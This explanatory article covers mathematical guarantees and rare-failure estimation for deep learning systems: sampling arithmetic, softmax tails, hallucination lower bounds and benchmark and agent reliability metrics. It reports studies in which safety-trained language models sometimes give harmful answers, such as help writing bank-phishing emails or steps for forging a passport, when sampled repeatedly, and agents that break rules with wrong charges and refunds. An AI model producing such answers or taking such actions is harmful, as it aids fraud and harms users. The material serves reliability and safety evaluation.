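# Predicting Deep Learning Performance with Mathematical Guarantees, and the Difficulty of Bounding Rare Failures

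## What would a guarantee about a deep learning system's performance say?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image recognition and the perception software in self-driving cars. Developers usually judge a deep learning system by its average performance, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. A mathematical guarantee is instead a limit on how often, or how badly, the system can fail. The limit follows from stated assumptions and covers inputs that nobody has tried. Such guarantees are hard to get for large language models, especially for rare failures, which will eventually occur under heavy use even though a short test will probably miss them.

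### Networks, training and sampling

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers that encodes an image or text, passes it through a series of layers and returns another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers produced by the inner layers are called activations. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

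Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers start from random values and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next: about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over $N$ examples,

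$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ an input and $y_i$ the desired output. The training program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of examples, makes the change, and repeats this a great many times. A kind of input that makes up a millionth of the data contributes about a millionth of the terms in that sum. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones.

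A language model is a network of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over the next word, or more precisely the next token. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it in post-training to give good responses and avoid harmful ones.

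To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random from the model's distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. At temperature 1 it follows the model's own probabilities, so a chatbot can refuse the same request a thousand times and then comply.

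### Failure in words and symbols

A deep learning system takes an input $x$ and produces an output $M(x)$. A test $C$ returns 1 if the output is wrong or harmful and 0 if it is acceptable. The test may be a fixed rule, a human reader or a second AI model acting as judge. A failure is any output for which $C=1$, so what counts as a failure depends on the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge that grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts grades of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the same models would have had equal or higher failure rates.

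The input distribution $D$ is the set of probabilities with which different inputs reach the system. Given $D$, the failure probability is the chance that a random input leads to a failure, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write as

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big).$$

The per-query failure probability, $p(x)$, is the chance of a failure when the input $x$ is fixed and only the choice of tokens is random. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability. It can be small without being zero. For some requests, Angell and colleagues got a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. The overall $p$ is the average of $p(x)$ over the input distribution. At temperature 0, the setting that Wu and Hilton study, $p(x)$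 is either 0 or 1, so whether a failure occurs depends only on the input.

The worst case is the most harmful behaviour over all allowed inputs, however unlikely each one is, so it doesn't depend on $D$. With a yes-or-no test, it is the largest value of $p(x)$ over the allowed set. Jones and colleagues use a less extreme measure, the "worst-query risk", which is the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ queries drawn at random. It tends to rise with $n$ and cannot exceed the true worst case.

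Average performance, failure probability and worst-case performance are different quantities, though people often treat them as one. Suppose that assistant A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given input, and that assistant B always fails on a few strange inputs, which together make up one query in a hundred million, and never fails on anything else.

| | Average score | Failure probability $p$ | Worst case (largest $p(x)$) | Expected failures in a million queries |
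|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 92% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Assistant B | 92% | 0.00000001 | 1 | 0.01 |

A and B get the same score because both fail too rarely to change it. Even if every failure scores zero, failures at A's rate lower a score out of 100 by at most 0.0001 points, far less than the rounding. Which assistant is more reliable depends on who is using it. B is a hundred times safer for ordinary users, but someone who wants to cause harm and has found one of the strange inputs can make B fail every time, while making A fail would take about a million attempts on average.

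### A million queries a day

An assistant answers one million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. How likely is at least one harmful output on a given day? A single query passes without failure with probability $1-p$. If the queries are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%.$$

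Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote, but they approximate this expression by $np=1$. That product is the expected number of failures per day, and it is close to the chance of at least one failure only when it is much smaller than 1. Here that chance is about 63%, since about 37% of days have no harmful output. Another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one is above 99.9%.

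Widely used systems can receive far more than a million queries a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, and OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At the June 2025 volume, a failure probability $p$ of one in a million would mean about 2,600 expected harmful outputs a day. Reducing that to one a day would require $p$ to be about 4 in 10 billion.

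The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the assistant runs at temperature 0, one prompt in a million makes it fail, and the day's million queries are 1,000 different prompts, each sent 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is still one a day, but the chance of any failure falls to about 0.1%, and a day with any failures has at least a thousand.

### What a guarantee has to state

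A usable guarantee about an assistant's safety might be that, for this version of the model at temperature 1, a query drawn at random from January's traffic has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that judge J marks as harmful. This would hold with 95% confidence, provided that the test queries were drawn independently from that same traffic. Each of these details is needed, so "the assistant is 99.9999% safe" is not yet a guarantee.

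The property specifies what must not happen, and it is often the weakest part of the guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* bases its analysis on a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic action, but says that nobody yet knows how to build one. A limit on how often a detector flags outputs limits harm only indirectly. If the detector misses half of all harmful outputs, a limit of one in a million on flagged outputs becomes a limit of two in a million on harmful ones.

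A guarantee may cover a fixed list of inputs, a distribution of inputs, or every input in a defined set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the choice of benchmark questions adds randomness. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not over the wider population.

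Assumptions connect the evidence to the claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to step in. One may conclude that its failure rate on the same kind of roads is probably below one per million miles, although by the arithmetic above, a car with exactly that rate would have a clean run 37% of the time. If other drivers then grow used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the car is the same. Engineers cannot test some assumptions of this kind before the system is in use. The National Academies single out one of these, that the training data vary in all the ways that matter for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

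The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, though it is easily confused with the one-in-a-million failure probability, which describes the assistant. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, the limit they computed each time would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. A mathematical proof needs no confidence level because it doesn't rely on a random sample.

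Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee differently, into a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is the property to be guaranteed. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a guarantee can cover only the outputs, not their effects on people. The verifier produces the proof or the limit. In their scheme, even a perfect proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a proof that the system is safe within the model supports a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that it is safe in reality. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and a million steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

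### Bounds, estimates and forecasts

A bound is a limit that provably holds if its assumptions do, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the failure probability at level 9. A bound can be true but too loose to be useful. "The error rate is below 100%" is a vacuous bound, and many published bounds in deep learning theory are hardly more informative.

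An estimate is a best guess that may be too high or too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) stress that these errors have different consequences. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms and misdirects auditing effort. They argue that an auditor worried about catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that tends to err high.

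A forecast is an estimate for an untested scale or condition. Jones and colleagues used a few hundred to a thousand queries to predict the risk of the worst query among tens of thousands. Their main method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, and a simpler one did so 72% of the time. They read both figures as a sign of bias and room to improve, since an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. A 95% bound may be too low at most 5% of the time, so the same number can deserve quite different amounts of trust depending on whether it is a forecast or a bound.

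The distinction between a guarantee and an estimate is not always sharp. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept as a guarantee an estimate of an upper bound that converges to the correct value as computing power grows. But after any finite amount of computing, the estimated bound may still be too low unless something is known about how fast it converges, so it is safer to treat it as an estimate rather than a guarantee when deciding whether to release a system.

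### Why so much rests on independent samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the system on $n$ random inputs, counting the failures $k$, and reporting $k/n$. This works because the inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that no draw influences another, so probabilities multiply, as in $(1-p)^n$. "Identically distributed" means that every draw comes from the same distribution $D$. If $D$ is also the distribution of inputs the system meets in use, the test inputs are representative of the real ones, and sampling theory gives the likely size of the error in $k/n$.

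Without these conditions, a count of failures describes little beyond the test set. Questions that an expert wrote to be difficult are not random draws from user traffic, and neither are prompts from an attacker who reuses what worked before. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume the same distribution in testing and use. If the two distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, even a perfectly accurate count of test failures no longer supports a guarantee about failures in use.

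Even when every assumption holds, rare failures are hard to measure. For small $p$, the typical relative error of $k/n$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. To measure a one-in-a-million failure probability to within roughly 10%, testers need $np=100$, or 100 million runs, which is a hundred days of the example assistant's traffic. With 10,000 runs, they would have a 1% chance of seeing any failure. Wu and Hilton point out that when $p$ is well below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. To get reference values for events as rare as one in a billion, they ran their models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was feasible because the models had at most four layers.

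Researchers have several ways of coping with this, and each buys its reach with different assumptions:

- Test counting turns the number of failures in a random sample, often zero, into an upper bound on $p$.
- Generalisation bounds, from learning theory, limit the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution.
- Conformal methods use a set of labelled examples to choose a threshold or a set of possible answers that keeps the error rate under a chosen cap.
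- Formal verification proves that no input in a defined set can violate a property.
- Rare-event sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so, or splits one rare event into a chain of likelier ones, as when six steps of one in ten make one in a million.
- Extreme-value forecasts extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the still riskier ones that a larger number of queries would contain.
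- Calculation from the weights models the activations inside the network mathematically and derives a failure probability from them, without needing a single example of a failure.

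## Why does a well-trained language model still sometimes produce a harmful output?

Training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without eliminating them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the probability of bad tokens more slowly as they become rarer. A harmful output can therefore be too rare to appear in a few test answers but still likely enough to appear in thousands.

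### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a language model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_V$ into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens and $T$ the temperature. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a positive probability. Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud and the answer can open in only three ways: "No" with a score of 10, "Sorry" with 8 and "Sure" with 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.004%, so "Sure" comes up about once in 25,000 answers. At temperature 0.5 that falls to about one in 500 million, and at temperature 2 it rises to about one in 200.

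The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. These probabilities are all positive, so under plain sampling every finite text can occur, including every harmful one. For example, if a harmful answer opens with "Sure", which has probability 0.00004, and continues for 99 more tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is $0.00004\times 0.9^{99}$, or roughly one in 850 million.

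A user who wants the help doesn't need that exact wording, however. The per-query failure probability adds up all the answers that count as failures:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y:\,C(y)=1}P(y\mid x).$$

If half of the answers that open with "Sure" are harmful, those harmful answers together add one in 50,000 to $p(x)$, although each is far less likely on its own. In this example, harmful answers are rare almost entirely because the model rarely samples "Sure" as the first token.

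### How little follows from a positive probability

The softmax argument applies to any model of this kind, however well trained, but it does not give a failure rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) acknowledge that a model that gives every text a positive probability will sometimes produce a false statement, but that what matters is how often. If all harmful answers together had a probability of $10^{-40}$, a service with 2.6 billion messages a day could expect its first harmful answer in about $10^{28}$ years. Computers also round small enough probabilities to exactly zero.

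That figure has to apply to the combined probability of all harmful answers. A probability of $10^{-40}$ is unremarkable for a single text, since any 40-token text has that probability if each token has a probability of one in ten.

Many systems also don't sample from the full softmax. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (here a setting, not a failure probability). Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write both in the same form:

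$$P_{\text{trunc}}(i)=\begin{cases}P(i)/Z & \text{if } i \text{ is in the allowed set}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as a widely used default for top-p. At 0.95, the allowed set in the fraud example is "No" and "Sorry", and "Sure" has a probability of exactly zero. For such a system it is simply false that every text can occur.

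Truncation removes unlikely tokens, though, and a harmful answer may not contain any. Top-p sampling keeps every token with a probability above $1-p$, so at $p = 0.95$ a token that opens a harmful answer stays in if its probability is 6%. Where many continuations are plausible, the allowed set is large. Hewitt and colleagues report that top-p sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, allows more than ten thousand words after "The". Top-p sampling can also cut harmless words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a setting of 0.95 rules out "was".

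*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero probability in the true distribution of text. This helps prevent nonsense, but it does not prevent harmful output, because the true distribution covers whatever people write, including instructions for fraud.

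With greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model in the example always answers "No." But the inputs still arrive at random, and for some of them the most probable answer is harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports failures at temperature 0 in all four models tested. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, failed in about 8% of answers at temperature 0 and about 3% at temperature 0.8.

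### Why training leaves a tail

Pre-training text contains some harmful material, so even a perfect predictor of that text would give harmful continuations a positive probability. The loss function raises that probability further. The loss on a single token, $-\ln P(y)$, goes to infinity as the probability of the actual next token $y$ goes to zero, so a model that rules out a token incurs an infinite loss if that token occurs. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe a language model, in what they call an idealisation, as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one that spreads a little probability over every word as a hedge.

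Giving a small probability to tokens that never occur barely raises a language model's loss. If those tokens get a total probability of $\epsilon$, the probabilities of all the others shrink by a factor of $1-\epsilon$, which raises the loss by $-\ln(1-\epsilon)\approx\epsilon$. If a harmful continuation has a probability of one in a million, removing it completely would lower the loss in that context by about a millionth. If the context makes up a millionth of the training text, the average loss would fall by about $10^{-12}$.

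The training steps show the same weakness. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each adjustment, is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=P(i)-\mathbf{1}[i=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for all others. Each step thus lowers the score of an absent token in proportion to its current probability. A bad token at 10% gets a strong push. At one in a million the push is 100,000 times weaker, and a probability of exactly zero would need a score of minus infinity. An input that never appears in training contributes no term to the loss and therefore no gradient. How the model behaves on it depends on what carries over from other inputs.

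Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a harmful answer to some request has a probability of one in a million, and training samples 100,000 answers to that request. There is about a 90% chance that the harmful answer never comes up and so is never penalized. Its probability may still fall, because all answers depend on the same weights, but the training signal doesn't measure whether it has.

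### Errors on facts seen only once

Theory gives a minimum rate for one kind of failure, hallucination, in which a language model makes a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala showed that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at least this often, even if its training data contain no errors.

The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then the chance that the next mention would concern a birthday not yet seen is about 20%. A model is calibrated if statements to which it gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays that were not in its training data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and each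 person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

In the simplest version of the result, with probability at least 99% over the choice of training data,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof assumes independent documents, no prompt, and facts so arbitrary that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that the training data repeat many times. For birthdays this version is vacuous, because the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82.

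Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". Any language model, they point out, can double as a classifier that labels a statement valid when its probability is above a threshold. Where no classifier can tell true statements from false ones, a calibrated model can't avoid producing false ones. For arbitrary facts this leads, again with 99% probability, to

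$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;r_1-\delta-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer, $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. They argue that $\delta$ should be small after pre-training, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss further. With $r_1$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta=0$, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least about 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.9% for a billion.

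In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. When they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

The theory covers common errors but not rare ones. In the birthday example, the term 2/364 alone subtracts about half a percentage point, so the bound can't establish an error rate as low as one in a million.

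The standard reply, which Kalai and colleagues make themselves, is that a model can abstain. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. By their scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the more cautious version lower, and Kalai and colleagues see this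 as a reason developers still end up with models that guess.

Abstaining helps only when a model's uncertainty is a reliable sign of error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that abstaining can't correct mistakes that come from a wrong internal model of the world. The language model may make those mistakes confidently. Abstentions are also sampled, like any other output. A model that answers "I don't know" 99.9% of the time still guesses about once in a thousand tries, and a model that usually refuses a harmful request can likewise sometimes comply.

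### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how often safety-trained models fail to refuse harmful requests. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One request asked how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Five models each answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

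| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The models' ranking by this number can also change with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

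These are shares of requests, and the share of harmful answers may be much lower. If each of the 232 requests had produced a single harmful answer, that would be about one in 13,500 of the model's 3.13 million answers. The comparison also changes both the number of answers and the temperature, so a single answer at temperature 1 would be a fairer starting point. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. If the chance on each try is 1 in 100,000, that falls to about 10%. Many requests that produced no harmful answer may therefore still have a small probability of producing one.

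Angell and colleagues tested only five small open models and left out reasoning models and longer conversations, so their percentages can't be applied to the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The same mechanism applies to any model that samples its answers, but the probability of a rare harmful answer has to be measured for each model. Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities from far fewer answers.

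### When the judge makes mistakes

At these rates, an automated judge's own errors can swamp the result. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable ones, the measured failure rate is

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

If the true rate $p$ is one in a million, $s=0.9$ and $f$ is one in 10,000, the measured rate is about a hundred times too high, and more than 99% of the flags are false.

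The judge in the experiment above was a small fine-tuned model, and Angell and colleagues list its fallibility as a limitation. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, a safe model would still show at least one "harmful" answer on 63% of requests, almost the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If every flag on Olmo's answers were false, a uniform false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000 would explain them all. At that rate, false alarms alone could not produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models, which may not hold if one of them writes more borderline answers. For example, one Llama answer that the judge graded 0.75 warned that forging a passport is illegal and then gave general steps for doing it.

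False alarms are fairly easy to check. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would add about 313 flags to 3.13 million answers, few enough for people to read. Missed failures are harder to check because people would have to find them among millions of unflagged answers.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Broadwater generated 100 answers at temperature 0 to each of 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, or 9,000 answers per model. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers into types, and Broadwater compared two of the models under three definitions of failure.

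| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Gemma looks 2.5 to 11 times worse, depending on the definition, but GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Gemma in none. The judge's instructions required an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so a safe and ethical answer without one counted as a non-refusal. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 judged answers by hand, too few to detect an error rate of one in a thousand. Repeated answers at temperature 0 are also often near-copies, so 9,000 of them provide much less information than 9,000 independent trials.

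According to Broadwater, a shallow test hides these failures. With three answers per prompt, Gemma had scored 0.978 out of 1 on the same prompts at the same temperature. Scoring the 9,000 answers by the same scheme, with half a point for a non-refusal and nothing for harmful content or gibberish, gives about 0.88. More repetition makes an average more precise but doesn't change its expected value, so most of that gap probably has another cause, such as a difference in grading between the two runs.

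## How much does an average benchmark score say about reliability?

An average benchmark score usually puts only a loose limit on how unreliable a system can be. A model that scores 90% may get the same 90% of questions right every time, or it may get each question wrong one time in ten. Testers can tell these two cases apart only by asking each question repeatedly.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

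Suppose a benchmark has $T$ questions and a model answers question $t$ correctly with probability $s_t$ on each independent attempt. Pass@1 is the average chance of success on one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed:

$$\text{pass@}1=\frac1T\sum_t s_t,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_t\big[1-(1-s_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1T\sum_t s_t^{\,k}.$$

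Pass@k suits tasks where a person or program can check the answers and keep a good one, such as writing proofs that a computer checks, while pass^k is for work in which every answer takes effect. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a question are correct, the standard estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of sets of $k$ attempts that contain only correct ones. With five correct answers out of six, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

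Two models with the same average can differ widely on these measures:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on any question one time in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 12.2% |
| Always fails on the same tenth of the questions | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model is better for someone who can check answers and try again. The second is easier to manage because once users know which questions it gets wrong, they can send those elsewhere.

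These two models are the extreme cases. For any model,

$$(\text{pass@}1)^k\;\le\;\text{pass}^k\;\le\;\text{pass@}1.$$

An average of 90% therefore guarantees that pass^4 is between 65.6% and 90%. At an average of 99.9%, the range narrows to between 99.6% and 99.9%, so a high enough average does guarantee reliability over a few attempts. Over a thousand attempts, however, an average of 99.9% guarantees only that pass^1000 is between 37% and 99.9%.

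### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary text and image prompts. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each prompt. The testers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code.

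The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and solved every family at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families under the strict rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single answers right and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Every model solved more families at least once than it solved every time, and the difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The top score was still 92.4% on December 4, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

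Much of this gap comes from requiring 16 right answers instead of one. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass only about 70% of families. Without that assumption, a 2.2% error rate is consistent with any family score from 64.8% (100% minus 16 times 2.2%) to 97.8%. Astra's actual score of 92.4% is near the top of that range, so its errors are concentrated in roughly ten of the 136 families.

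The errors are also concentrated in certain types. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of wrong answers as failures of visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped far less on these than on text. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. These failures would probably be less common in a text-only service than the overall score suggests.

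Astra's 2.2% error rate on this exam is probably higher than its error rate on easy questions in ordinary use, because the exam's seed questions were selected for having caused failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd. People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but Faisal gives the raters' average on a single attempt as 90.8%, below the top models. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 21% of families, though the real figure would be higher if people's mistakes cluster too.

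### Reliability of agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, using GAIA's 165 web-browsing and file-handling tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. They computed twelve metrics in four dimensions.

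| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar actions and at similar cost | Low for outcomes and costs; smaller models often did as well as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much success drops after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Little drop after faults and format changes; large differences between models after rewording |
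| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches success better in recent models, but separates failures no better on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare catastrophic actions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In late November 2026, Princeton University's *Key Findings* page, which accompanies the study's leaderboard, still had this conclusion and covered the same 24 months. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus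 4.7, are older than the leaders on Humanity's First Exam.

Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability follows from how the study defines consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

An agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1 on $C_{\text{out}}$, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that improves from one success in five to four in five scores 0.36 before and after, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so $C_{\text{out}}$ can stay flat while pass^k shows a large gain for users who need every run to work.

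Five runs also reveal only common failures. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs will succeed in all five about 99.5% of the time and appear perfectly consistent. The study's finding is therefore about agents that often succeed on one run and fail on the next. The study set the temperature to zero where possible, but rounding errors that vary with server load can still change an answer.

### A hundred steps in a row

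The same arithmetic applies to a long task in which every step must succeed. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $q$, the task succeeds with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of $0.99^{1/100}\approx 99.99\%$ per step, which is about a hundred times fewer errors.

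If errors at different steps aren't independent, a 99% success rate per step guarantees almost nothing about the whole task. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the failure chances for each step, which is 100% over 100 steps. The task could fail every time, if every run contains exactly one error, or succeed 99% of the time, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. At 99.99% per step, the sum is 1%, so the task succeeds at least 99% of the time however the errors are related.

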